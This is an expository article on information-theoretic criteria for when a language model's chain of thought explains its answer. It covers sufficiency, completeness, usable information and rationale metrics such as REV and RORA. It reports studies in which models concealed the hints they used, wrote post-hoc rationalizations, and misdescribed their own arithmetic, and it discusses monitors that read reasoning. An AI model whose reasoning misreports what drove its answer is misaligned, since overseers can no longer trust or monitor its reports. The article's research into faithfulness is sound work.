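# Formal criteria for when a model's intermediate reasoning explains its answer

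## The setting: a question, a reasoning text and an answer

A large language model is a program that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Since the early 2020s, developers have prompted or trained these models to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. The steps often make the answer more accurate. They also look like an explanation of it, and many people use them as one. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025. GPT-4o marked 217 of them as having central claims that depend on the chain of thought reflecting what the model that wrote it actually computed.

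Whether anyone should rely on the text in this way is partly a question of definition, and much of the definition is mathematical. It uses three random variables: Q is the question, meaning the whole prompt, including anything someone has inserted into it; R is the reasoning text; and A is the final answer. They are random because prompts vary and because a model run twice on the same prompt can write two different texts.

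### How a model writes R and then A

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the process as a recursion. The sequence starts as S₀ = Q, and each step adds one token:

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

Here M is one run of the model and ⊕ means "append". Each run can do only a limited amount of computation, and only the tokens carry over to the next run. (Real systems cache internal values to save time, but the cache holds only what the model could recompute from the tokens.) Levy and colleagues compare this to a person whose memory resets every ten seconds and who can add one word to a whiteboard before each reset. The person must write down anything they want to carry forward, but they may do several mental calculations between words, and they may use abbreviations that only they understand.

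The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

log p(R | Q) = Σ log p(rᵢ | Q, r₁ … rᵢ₋₁)

The same rule gives the probability of an answer. When an ordinary model writes A, its input contains both the question and the reasoning text, so the relevant quantity is p(A | Q, R). Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, draw the situation as a graph with two routes to the answer:

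```
Q ────────► R ────────► A
│                       ▲
└───────────────────────┘
```

An arrow means that one variable can influence another. Along the upper route, the question Q shapes the reasoning text R, which shapes the answer A. The lower arrow runs directly from Q to A, so the model can bypass its own text. The usual architecture leaves this route open because the question's tokens are still available when the model writes the answer. If the lower arrow had no effect, p(A | Q, R) would equal p(A | R). Bottleneck training, covered later, closes the direct route by removing the question before the model writes the answer. R does not necessarily cause A just because the model writes it first.

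### A hint that leaves no trace

In an example Anthropic published in April 2025, its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered a multiple-choice question with D. When the researchers inserted made-up metadata pointing to C into the prompt, the model switched to C, but its reasoning text did not mention the metadata. Across all the kinds of hint in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint it had used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. The reasoning texts that left out the hint were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

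Reasoning models produce a thinking text and then a visible reply, which often has a short explanation of its own. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint swayed one of 12 open-weight models. In 55.4% of cases only the thinking text acknowledged the hint, in 0.5% only the visible reply did, and in 11.8% neither did. Someone who read only the replies would have missed most of the acknowledgments in the thinking texts, so R will mean the thinking text wherever a model has one.

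The first systematic findings date from 2023. Barez and colleagues recount that Miles Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. The reordering cut the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks, but the reasoning texts never mentioned it. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues cut texts short to look for post-hoc reasoning, which is text written to fit an answer the model has already chosen. The text changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions and more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. Larger models relied on the text less on most tasks.

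A reasoning text that never mentions a hint can still carry the hint's influence to the answer. The hint can change what the model writes, and what it writes can then change the answer, so the influence follows the upper route of the graph. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that many such texts are incomplete rather than unfaithful, because any readable text has to compress what the model computed. They used causal mediation analysis, which splits an effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that does not, and found that texts with no mention of the hint still carried some of its effect.

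They also drew many samples per question to see whether any would mention the hint. When the prompt attributed the hint to a Stanford professor, the chance of at least one mention in 16 samples was close to 0.9 for one small model and below 0.5 for two others. For hints in metadata, the kind in Anthropic's example, extra samples made little difference. A mention in one sample out of 16 is also of little use to a reader who has one of the other 15. Still, the core of the objection stands. If the reasoning text doesn't mention a hint, we can't tell from that alone whether the hint affected the answer through the reasoning text or directly.

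### Three meanings of "explanation"

This dispute is partly about what "explanation" means. People expect at least three different things from an explanation, and a text can provide one of them without the others.

One kind of explanation is a derivation, a text from which the answer follows. Levy and colleagues use the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which a fixed rule computes each number from all the earlier ones. If a program writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and then 42, a reader who knows the rule can compute 42 from the numbers before it. But the list does not determine the computation. Another program could work out two numbers at a time and print only the second, and a third could add ten to every number it prints and subtract it again on reading. The test for this kind of explanation is how much uncertainty about the answer A remains given the reasoning text R, and whether the question Q would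 reduce it further.

A record of what caused the answer has to meet a stricter standard. Barez and colleagues use "explanation" in this sense, to mean an account of why and how the model produced its output. They require it to be a correct causal abstraction, a simplified causal model that keeps the factors that mattered and may drop the rest. Establishing this requires changing the text, or something inside the model, and observing what happens to the answer, because reading the text is not enough.

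An explanation can also help people predict what a model will do. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists learning a better internal model for future decisions as one of the uses people have for explanations. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe a test of this kind called forward simulation, in which people who see the input and the explanation, but have no access to the model, try to say what the model decided. The criterion is then how much better a specified reader predicts with the text than without it, so the result depends on the reader.

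Suppose the text in Anthropic's example argues for C. It works as a derivation, because a reader can follow it to the answer. As a causal record, it omits the factor that changed the answer. It is also misleading as a guide to behaviour, because anyone who believed it would expect the model to answer C on the clean prompt too, where it had answered D.

Work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Barez and colleagues also recount, found a different kind of mismatch between explanation and computation. To add 36 and 59, the model used something like a lookup table ("a number near 36 plus a number near 60") alongside features that do addition. When researchers asked how it had got the sum, its reply described the school method of carrying digits. That description is a valid derivation and predicts the answer, 95, but it is a poor record of how the model computed it.

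### Faithful, plausible, correct

Faithfulness belongs to the causal sense. Jacovi and Goldberg define it as how accurately an interpretation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the interpretation is to people. They describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words in the input when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users who trust the more convincing highlights make better decisions, even though the highlights are, by design, unrelated to how the model decided. So neither users' approval of an interpretation nor their success with it is evidence that it is faithful.

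Faithfulness is also separate from correctness. The computer scientist Oana-Maria Camburu, in a definition that *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes, warns against confusing faithfulness with giving the right argument for the task, which is independent of how the model decided. A text can give a triangle's hypotenuse as 16, then use the true value of 13 without comment and reach the right perimeter. The answer is correct, but the written steps are not the ones that led to it. Conversely, a model that reasons badly but records that reasoning accurately has produced a faithful text. Barez and colleagues are not quite consistent here. They count sound reasoning among four conditions that they call jointly necessary, but also grant that it is not strictly required, since the model can itself reason wrongly. It seems cleaner to leave soundness out. Jacovi and Goldberg also give a practical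 reason to do so. A test built on correct-answer labels tends to measure what people think the model should have done, but we also need to be able to explain its mistakes.

They also doubted that any method would ever be strictly faithful, and asked for criteria that come in degrees, as some quantities in information theory do.

### Code lengths, bits and nats

Suppose a sender has to report which of four outcomes occurred, and their probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The sender can use the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111. None of them begins another, so the receiver always knows where one ends. Their lengths are 1, 2, 3 and 3 binary digits, and each length equals −log₂ p, where p is the outcome's probability. In any code of this kind, the lengths ℓ must satisfy Σ 2^(−ℓ) ≤ 1, so once the sum reaches 1, shortening one codeword requires lengthening another. The average length is lowest when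 each outcome gets −log₂ p digits.

Real probabilities are seldom exact powers of one half. Arithmetic coding handles this by encoding a whole text at once. It gives every possible text a slice of the interval from 0 to 1, with width equal to the text's probability p, and sends just enough binary digits to identify a point inside the slice, about −log₂ p of them. Three tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2 make a text of probability 1/16, which takes 4 digits. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, interpret −log p(A | R) in this way, as the length of the encoded answer for a receiver who already has the reasoning text and the model's predictions from it.

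The unit is the bit for base-2 logarithms and the nat for natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.443 bits. Machine-learning papers mostly use nats because training losses use natural logarithms.

To illustrate the measures, let A be the result of a fair coin toss. Q is a photograph that clearly shows the result, and R is a note from a witness who reports the wrong result one time in ten, at random.

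**Entropy** is the average code length of an outcome, and so the uncertainty about it before one has looked at anything:

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log p(a)

The fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.469 bits.

**Conditional entropy** is the average uncertainty that remains after reading something else:

H(A | R) = −Σ p(r, a) log p(a | r)

Whoever has the witness's note still faces a nine-to-one gamble, which again comes to 0.469 bits.

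**Mutual information** is the reduction in uncertainty that one variable brings about another:

I(R; A) = H(A) − H(A | R)

The note carries 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits of information about the face. The measure is symmetric, so the face carries as much information about the note.

**Conditional mutual information** is what one variable still adds for somebody who already has another:

I(Q; A | R) = H(A | R) − H(A | Q, R)

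The photograph removes all remaining doubt, so it adds 0.469 bits of information to the note. If the witness never erred, the photograph would add nothing. Conditioning can also increase mutual information. Two independent fair coin flips have zero mutual information, but once we know whether they match, either result determines the other, so their conditional mutual information is 1 bit.

**Kullback–Leibler divergence**, or KL divergence, compares two probability distributions. It is the average number of extra digits one pays for using a code designed for q when the outcomes really follow p:

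D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

Encoding the bent coin as if it were fair wastes 0.531 bits per toss, while encoding the fair coin as if it were bent wastes 0.737 bits, so the order of the two distributions matters.

Entropy and mutual information are averages over many questions, texts and answers. A single transcript gives only its own code lengths, such as −log p(A | R), which can be large for a surprising answer even when the average is small. The measures also do not show causation. R and A can share a lot of information because the text influenced the answer, or because the question influenced both. The witness's note, for example, carries 0.531 bits about the coin but had no effect on how it landed.

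## Whether the reasoning text contains what determines the answer

If a reasoning text works as a derivation, a reader can recover the answer from it, and going back to the question tells the reader nothing more about the answer. Jia and colleagues turn these two expectations into formal properties. A text has **sufficiency** when it leaves little uncertainty about the answer:

H(A | R) is low

It has **completeness** when the question adds almost nothing about the answer for someone who already has the text:

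I(Q; A | R) ≈ 0

Sufficiency and completeness depend only on how often each combination of question, text and answer occurs. In both definitions, A is the answer the model actually gives, so a text that consistently leads to a wrong answer can have both properties. The third property, necessity, depends on what would happen to the answer if someone changed the text, so transcripts alone are not enough to establish it.

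### Splitting the information about the answer

Together, the question and the text carry I(Q, R; A) = H(A) − H(A | Q, R) bits about the answer. Adding and subtracting H(A | R) splits this into two parts:

I(Q, R; A) = [H(A) − H(A | R)] + [H(A | R) − H(A | Q, R)]
= I(R; A) + I(Q; A | R)

The term I(R; A) is what a reader learns about the answer from the text alone, and I(Q; A | R) is what the question then adds. Whatever uncertainty remains, H(A | Q, R), comes from the random choice of tokens when the model writes the answer. The second bracket also gives

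H(A | R) = I(Q; A | R) + H(A | Q, R)

Neither term on the right can be negative, so I(Q; A | R) is never larger than H(A | R). A perfectly sufficient text is therefore always complete, although Jia and colleagues call their three properties logically independent. A complete text need not be sufficient. If a model ignores both the question and its reasoning text and picks yes or no at random, every text is complete because the question doesn't help to predict the answer, but no text is sufficient because the text doesn't help either. The inequality is guaranteed only when both sides are computed from the same probabilities. Jia and colleagues compute sufficiency with an outside reference model and completeness mainly with the model under study, so their measured values need not obey it.

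The names vary between fields. In statistics, a summary of data is "sufficient" for an unknown quantity when the full data add no further information about that quantity, which is closer to the meaning of "completeness" here. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026), a paper on agents that pursue goals, likewise uses "sufficiency gap" for a quantity of the same form as I(Q; A | R).

The same total can be split in the other order:

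I(Q, R; A) = I(Q; A) + I(A; R | Q)

I(A; R | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, R) measures how much the text adds about the answer for someone who already has the question. It is easy to confuse with completeness, which requires a small I(Q; A | R) and matters to someone checking a derivation. A large I(A; R | Q) is useful to someone who has the prompt and is deciding whether to read the reasoning as well. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, prove that I(A; R | Q) must be above zero for the text to help a monitor, a program that reads reasoning to predict some property of the output. They also prove that a positive value is not enough, since the text may be informative about some other aspect of the output. *CASE* (2026) presents a training method with two separate targets, raising I(A; R | Q) and lowering I(Q;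 A | R).

### Four texts for one XOR problem

Suppose the question Q is two independent fair bits and the answer A is their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Q has 2 bits of entropy and A has 1. The model always answers correctly and follows one of four policies for its reasoning text: it writes only the answer, copies the question, writes only the first bit, or always writes "let me think".

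| Reasoning text R | H(R) | H(A\|R) | I(R;A) | I(Q;A\|R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A copy of the question | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The first bit alone | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "Let me think" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The bare answer and the copy both leave no uncertainty about A, so both are perfectly sufficient and complete. Neither explains the answer, because the bare answer shows no working and the copy leaves all the work to the reader. In a text with actual working, such as "the first bit is 1, the second is 0, they differ, so the answer is 1", the two input bits determine every other word, so H(R) is 2 and the whole row is identical to the copy's. Shannon's quantities depend on which questions and answers a text lets an ideal reader tell apart, and that reader can make the same distinctions from the copy as from the working.

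The first bit is half of what a reader needs, but it gets the same values as "let me think" in the last three columns. If the first bit is 1, the answer is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, depending on the second. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, use XOR to reject some common measures of causal strength for a similar reason. Changing one input flips the output for every fixed value of the other input, but the output's overall statistics stay the same. In a reasoning text, a step-by-step plot of information about the answer would stay at 0 after the model wrote the first bit and jump to 1 after it wrote the second, which would make the first step look useless.

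The copy also exposes a weakness in completeness. The question cannot tell a reader more about the answer than the reader still has to learn about the question, so

I(Q; A | R) ≤ H(Q | R)

Any text that identifies its question is therefore complete, however the model reached its answer. A model could restate the problem, write nonsense and then answer directly from the prompt, and its text would still count as complete.

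This matters for the hinted prompts described earlier, which Jia and colleagues present as the standard example of a completeness failure. Suppose half of all prompts contain a hint that switches the answer from D to C, and the reasoning text is the same either way. Then H(A | R) is 1 bit, and because the question resolves all of that uncertainty, I(Q; A | R) is also 1 bit. Now suppose the model writes an argument for C when the hint is present, still without mentioning the hint. The answer can now be inferred from the text, so I(Q; A | R) falls to 0. The text is formally complete even though it still doesn't tell the reader what changed the answer. Completeness detects an undisclosed influence only when neither the answer nor the influence can be inferred from the text.

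*CASE* partly avoids this problem by intervening. Its training procedure keeps a reasoning text fixed, replaces the instruction, and trains the model to give the same answer. This tests combinations of question and text that rarely or never occur in ordinary transcripts, so the observational quantity can't measure them.

### The cheapest sufficient text is the answer

The criterion could also require simplicity by choosing, among all texts that determine the answer, the one that carries the least information about the question. This would rule out a copy of the question, but it would also rule out the working.

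If a text fixes the answer, then H(A | R) = 0 and anyone who has R also has A. Adding A to R changes nothing, and the chain rule gives

I(Q; R) = I(Q; R, A) = I(Q; A) + I(Q; R | A)

I(Q; A) depends only on the questions and answers, not on the text, so the penalty I(Q; R) is smallest when I(Q; R | A) = 0, that is, when the text reveals nothing about the question beyond what the answer already reveals. The bare answer satisfies this. In the XOR example, the penalty is 1 bit for the bare answer and 1 + 1 = 2 bits for the copy. The extra bit shows which of two possible inputs led to the answer (01 or 10, for instance). Any explanation of this particular answer would need that bit, but the criterion penalizes including it.

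Measured by Shannon entropy, the simplest sufficient text is again the answer or a code for it. Since R determines A, H(R) is at least H(A), and the bare answer reaches that minimum, as does any relabelling of it, such as "red" for 1 and "blue" for 0.

Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, prove a more general version. The information bottleneck is a method for finding a summary of one variable that is short but still predicts another. In the notation used here, it gives each text the score

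I(R; A) − β I(Q; R)

where β, between 0 and 1, sets the price of a bit. Suppose the question determines the answer and the text is computed from the question. Then I(R; A) cannot exceed I(Q; R), so the score is at most (1 − β) I(R; A), and this is at most (1 − β) H(A). The bare answer reaches that limit for every β in the range. At β = 1/2, the XOR texts score 0.5 for the bare answer, 0 for the copy, 0 for "let me think" and −0.5 for the first bit. So the text with half of the relevant facts comes last, below a phrase with no content.

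Allowing the text to be less than perfectly sufficient doesn't rule out trivial solutions. Suppose a model writes the bare answer with probability α and otherwise leaves the text blank. Both I(R; A) and I(Q; R) equal α H(A), so no other text with the same I(Q; R) predicts the answer better. Kolchinsky and colleagues show that such trivial mixtures match the best possible score at every level of compression. An interesting summary may score equally well, but the score can't distinguish it from a trivial one, and they conclude that finding useful summaries generally requires some further measure of quality. The problem persists in approximate form when the question only nearly determines the answer, and also when H(R) replaces I(Q; R) as the measure of compression.

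They demonstrated it on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. At one setting, their network sorted the ten digits into three groups: the 1s, the 7s, and the other eight digits. Other runs at the same setting produced different groups. The digits are about equally common, so any split into groups of eight, one and one gets nearly the same score, even if the digits in a group have nothing in common.

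People who evaluate written rationales have encountered some that only state the answer. *RORA* (2024) warns that a bad rationale can score very highly by restating the label it is supposed to justify. *REV* (2022) describes vacuous rationales as common in model output, and argues that being able to predict a label from a rationale does not show how much new information the rationale provides to support that label.

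I(A; R | Q) does not exclude the bare answer either, because it reaches its maximum, H(A | Q), when R is the answer. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that maximising it could lead a model to put its output into its reasoning. They did not see this in their experiments, and conjecture that this is because models naturally tend to reason in steps and because the output is not yet settled while the model is writing the text. The second reason seems weakest for questions the model can answer without reasoning, such as the school science questions on which Lanham and colleagues found that the text seldom mattered.

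### When the question determines the text

A separate problem is that I(A; R | Q) cannot exceed H(R | Q), the uncertainty about the text given the question. If the software always picks the most probable token, the same question always produces the same text, so H(R | Q) and I(A; R | Q) are both 0. This holds for all four XOR texts.

Suppose a model writes the XOR result in its reasoning and then bases its answer only on that text. Changing the written 1 to a 0 always changes the answer, so the answer depends entirely on the text. But someone who knows the question and how the model behaves can already work out both the text and the answer, so they learn nothing from the text. Janzing and colleagues give this as a reason not to use conditional mutual information as a general measure of causal strength. If one variable is a copy of another, the measure is zero however strongly the copy influences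 the outcome. They propose instead that when the outcome has no other cause, the strength of an influence should equal the ordinary mutual information, which is 1 bit here.

Adding some noise makes the measure look even stranger. Let the model write the wrong XOR result with probability ε and always repeat whatever it wrote as its answer. Then I(A; R | Q) equals H(A | Q), the uncertainty that the errors create:

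| Error rate ε | I(A;R\|Q), in bits |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.469 |
| 0.01 | 0.081 |
| 0 | 0 |

The answer depends on the text in the same way in every row, but the measure falls as the model improves. A researcher who tracked it during training could conclude that the model's answers were gradually coming to depend less on its reasoning. *Potential Conditional Mutual Information* (2017) identifies the distribution of inputs as the cause. If a variable hardly varies, its measured effect vanishes even though the mechanism is unchanged. The paper proposes evaluating the mechanism under a distribution of inputs fixed in advance.

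The same limit applies to single steps. *Making Slow Thinking Faster* (2025), which describes a way to shorten reasoning texts, proves that the information a step adds about the answer, given all the other steps, is at most the step's entropy given the steps before it. The proof is sound, but a model may still need a predictable step. In long addition, for example, the earlier lines determine each carried digit, so the carry has zero entropy given those lines, but a model that hasn't written it down may get the next column wrong.

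A large value of I(A; R | Q) also needs careful interpretation, because it is the same whether the text led to the answer or was written to fit it. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) studies a setting where the answer comes first and a model then writes reasoning towards it. It treats the dependence between text and answer, given the question, as "anchoring", a fault to be reduced. *CASE* and Anwar and colleagues try to increase the same quantity. Both positions are reasonable, since the first concerns the answer's influence on the text and the second concerns the text's influence on the answer. Anwar and colleagues note that the quantity can be positive for post-hoc explanations.

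### No new information about the correct answer

So far A has been the model's own answer. People usually want reasoning because it makes the answer more likely to be right, so let A* be the correct answer. A model that works only from the question has no other access to A*, and therefore I(A*; R | Q) = 0. Splitting I(Q, R; A*) in both orders gives

I(Q; A*) = I(R; A*) + I(Q; A* | R)

The last term cannot be negative, so

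I(R; A*) ≤ I(Q; A*)

Processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about something else (the data-processing inequality). A reasoning text computed from the question alone therefore cannot give an ideal reader more information about the correct answer, A*, than the question does. This holds even if the text is written using random choices, provided they have no connection to A*. A search result could add information because it can bring in facts from outside the question.

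For many problems, the bound allows no improvement. The question "What is the smaller prime factor of 8051?" determines the answer, 83, so the uncertainty H(A* | Q) is zero. A text with the line 8051 = 90² − 7² = 83 × 97 therefore adds no Shannon information, though it helps anyone who could not factor the number in their head.

*Reasoning as Compression* (2026) comes close to the same difficulty. It treats the prompt as side information that is always available when the model answers, and its answer variable is the correct answer. By the argument above, under the true probabilities, the reasoning adds no information about the correct answer beyond what the prompt provides. It can add information only under the probabilities of an imperfect predictor that is still uncertain of the answer given the prompt.

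The inequality does not apply in this form to the model's own answer, because the text can influence that answer. A model asked to pick a side of a coin might write "heads" or "tails" at random in its reasoning and then repeat it as its answer. The text then carries 1 bit of information about the answer, while the question carries none.

Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) argue in *Why think step by step?* that reasoning can improve inferences, even though it brings in no new data from the world, because training data is local. For example, encyclopedia pages about countries name the capital, and pages about cities describe the climate, but few pages on France describe the climate of its capital. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can join two facts it has seen often, instead of guessing at a connection it has rarely or never seen.

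They prove this for a chain of variables in which the model sees only neighbouring pairs during training, under an objective that also pulls its predictions towards uniform ones. For variables that never appear together, the model's direct prediction is uniform, and going through the intermediate variables gives an estimate closer to the truth. Suppose U, V and W are binary variables, where V repeats U with probability 0.9 and W repeats V with probability 0.9. If U is 1, the true probability that W is 1 is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, but the direct prediction is 0.5. If training has lowered each learned probability from 0.9 to 0.86, going through V gives 0.86² + 0.14², or about 0.76. The model has the value of U in both cases, and the estimates differ only because one goes through V.

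Prystawski and colleagues then trained small transformers from scratch on ten artificial networks of 100 variables each, holding out 25 strongly related pairs per network. Intermediate steps improved the estimates for those pairs only when the training samples came from local neighbourhoods. Letting the model choose its own intermediate variables worked about as well as giving it the ideal ones. This is good evidence for one mechanism in small models, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit in large models comes from that mechanism.

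This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, which concerns a reader who can extract everything the question implies. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) lists the rule that deterministic transformations cannot increase information as one of three "seeming paradoxes" of information theory, and attributes them partly to the assumption that observers have unlimited computing capacity. Every actual reader of a reasoning text has limited capacity, so the text can give that reader information they could not extract from the question.

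### Averages and single texts

Because these quantities are averages, they can be good even when individual texts are poor. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (Lumbantobing and Situngkir, 2026) derives the identity H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, R) = I(A; R | Q) and concludes that informative reasoning "will always narrow" the model's predictions. This holds on average, but not necessarily for a particular text.

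Suppose a model is asked the same question many times. In 80% of runs it writes a confident text and answers yes. In the other 20% it writes a doubtful text and answers yes or no with equal probability. It answers yes 90% of the time overall, so a reader's uncertainty about the answer before seeing the text is 0.469 bits. After reading, the uncertainty is zero for a confident text and 1 bit for a doubtful one, an average of 0.2 bits. The mutual information between the text and the answer is therefore 0.469 − 0.2 = 0.269 bits, even though a doubtful text makes the reader more uncertain.

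The contribution of a single text and answer is log₂ [p(A | Q, R) / p(A | Q)], which compares the answer's probability with and without the text:

| Text and answer | How often | Contribution, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Confident, yes | 80% | 0.152 |
| Doubtful, yes | 10% | −0.848 |
| Doubtful, no | 10% | 2.322 |

The average of these values, weighted by frequency, is 0.269. In the "doubtful, yes" case, the text lowered the probability of the answer that followed it from 0.9 without the text to 0.5 with it. The value for that case is therefore negative, although the average is positive. Anwar and colleagues use a similar estimate for individual texts, which compares an answer's probability after its own text with its average probability over a group of texts for the same prompt. This estimate can also be negative.

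Averaging over many questions can hide failures in the same way. Suppose that in 20 of 1,000 prompts, the answer is determined by a hint that the reasoning text omits. If each of those cases contributes a full bit to I(Q; A | R) and the rest contribute nothing, the average is 0.02 bits. That is near zero by most standards, so the whole set of texts would count as complete, including the 20 that omit the hint. Jia and colleagues guarded against this in one comparison of training methods by repeating it on only the cases where the model had followed the hint.

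## Usable information: what a limited reader can extract

Shannon's measures assume a reader who can work out everything a text implies. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) replaces that reader with a specified set of predictors, such as all linear classifiers or all the networks one can get by fine-tuning a particular language model. The paper calls this set a **predictive family**, written V, and calls the information its members can extract **V-information**, or usable information.

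Each predictor f takes a text, or no text (∅), and outputs a probability for every possible answer. The family of predictors must satisfy a condition called optional ignorance: for any distribution that some member can output, the family must also contain a member that outputs it for every text and for ∅. An extra text therefore cannot make the best available prediction worse on average. Neural networks usually satisfy optional ignorance because setting some weights to zero removes an input's effect on the output.

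The V-entropy is the lowest average code length that members of the family can reach or approach:

H_V(A | R) = inf E[−log f[R](A)], over all f in V

H_V(A) is the same quantity with ∅ in place of the text, and the usable information in R about A is the difference, H_V(A) − H_V(A | R). For a reader who already has the question, the conditional form is

I_V(R → A | Q) = H_V(A | Q) − H_V(A | Q, R)

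If V contains every possible function, these quantities equal Shannon's. For smaller families, the usable information that X provides about Y can differ from what Y provides about X. For example, many readers can multiply 83 by 97, but few can recover the two factors from 8051.

In the XOR problem, suppose the reader is a linear classifier, which adds up one weight for each input bit and each word of the text and turns the total into a probability. No linear classifier can compute XOR from the two bits. Given only the question, its best prediction is probability 1/2 for each answer, so H_V(A | Q) is 1 bit.

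| Reasoning text R | I(A;R\|Q), ideal reader | I_V(R→A\|Q), linear reader |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 0 | 1 |
| A copy of the question | 0 | 0 |
| The first bit alone | 0 | 0 |
| "Let me think" | 0 | 0 |
| Full working, ending in the answer | 0 | 1 |

Unlike Shannon's quantities, usable information distinguishes the full working from the copy, because the copy doesn't make the answer any easier for the linear reader to extract. But the bare answer still scores as high as the working, and much of the later work on these measures is meant to fix that.

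### How computation creates usable information

Xu and colleagues illustrate the idea with RSA encryption. Someone with unlimited computing power could convert between the encrypted and plain messages, so both carry the same Shannon information about the message's topic. A person or a language model can predict the topic from the plain message but almost never from the encrypted one. Decryption therefore adds no Shannon information, but it raises the usable information from about zero to whatever the reader can get from the plain message.

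For a smaller example, suppose the question is 47 × 86 and the reader can add but not multiply. From the size of the numbers and their last digits, the reader can narrow the answer to, say, 100 equally likely candidates, which leaves log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits of uncertainty. The text "47 × 80 = 3760 and 47 × 6 = 282" lets the reader get 4042 by addition, so it provides 6.64 bits of usable information about the answer. Its Shannon information about the answer, given the question, is zero because the question already determines the answer.

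### The gain from a single text

*Understanding Dataset Difficulty* extended the measure to single cases. More exactly, *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) defines **pointwise V-information** by comparing two predictors from the family, g, which reads the text, and g′, which does not. With the question available to both, the gain is

log g[q, r](a) − log g′[q](a)

If the text raises the reader's probability for the answer from 0.1 to 0.8, the gain is ln 0.8 − ln 0.1 = ln 8, or 2.08 nats (3 bits). If the reader starts at 0.5 instead, the gain is only ln 1.6 = 0.47 nats. As with Shannon information, a single text can have a negative gain, but the average gain for the family's best predictors cannot be negative.

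These quantities are much easier to estimate than mutual information between long texts, since training a model on examples is enough. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error when the log-probabilities are bounded. For typical families of predictors, the bound shrinks in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of examples, and it grows with the complexity of the family. A very flexible family may therefore overfit, while a very simple one may miss real relationships. The proof also assumes that training finds the best predictor for the sample, which nobody can guarantee for a large neural network.

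### Subtracting what a vacuous rationale gives

*REV* tries to stop a restated answer from earning credit. For each question and answer, a program combines the two into a plain statement b, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." This serves as the vacuous rationale. One evaluator, g′, learns to predict the answer from b alone, and another, g, learns to predict it from b together with the rationale r. Both are fine-tuned copies of T5 Large, a language model from 2019, trained on rationales that people wrote. The score is

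log g[r, b](a) − log g′[b](a)

A rationale that only repeats the statement should score about zero.

The main test used ECQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Human-written rationales averaged 0.79, those from a model that had seen the correct answer 0.78, those from a model that answered first and then explained 0.58, and those from a model that explained first 0.56. Crowdworkers who judged 230 examples ranked the four sources in the same order. Two older metrics, which measure how much a rationale improves a predictor's accuracy, ranked the last two sources in the opposite order, and both gave high scores to the vacuous statements.

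The score is also lower for sentences that contain the answer but are unrelated to the question. Such sentences, taken from a knowledge base, averaged 0.26, while human rationales for the same questions averaged 1.14. For a question about how a dog communicates with another dog, the sentence "Bark is covering" scored −4.37.

*REV* scores reasoning regardless of whether the answer is right. On commonsense questions, chains of thought from GPT-3 averaged 0.92 and those from Google's LaMDA averaged 0.99, although GPT-3 was right 77% of the time and LaMDA only 59%. Both models wrote reasoning that supported the answers they went on to give, right or wrong. A measure of derivation should score such reasoning highly, so a high score is no reason to trust the answer.

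### Making the evaluator ignore leaked labels

*RORA* found that the subtraction fails on some data. On StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions, the bare answer scored 0.147 under *REV*, while the human-written facts scored −0.038. *RORA* attributes such failures to the vacuous statement, which can reveal the answer and leave little for the rationale to add. This can only partly explain the StrategyQA result, because the bare answer's average gain of 0.147 means that the vacuous statement left at least that much uncertainty.

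Restating the question scored even higher, at 0.436. *REV*'s evaluators receive the vacuous statement but not the question, so a restated question adds information, and comparing the two probably reveals which answer the statement contains. A human reader already has the question and would learn nothing from the restatement.

*RORA* takes a different approach, in three stages:

1. A small, weak model learns to predict the answer from the rationale alone. A standard attribution method finds the words that drive its predictions. The idea is that such a model is too simple to follow an argument, so the words it relies on are mostly leaks ("label leakage" is the usual term).
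2. A second model rewrites those words to fit each possible answer and leaves the rest of the rationale as it was. One version might now end in "The answer is True" and another in "The answer is False", with the same facts before it.
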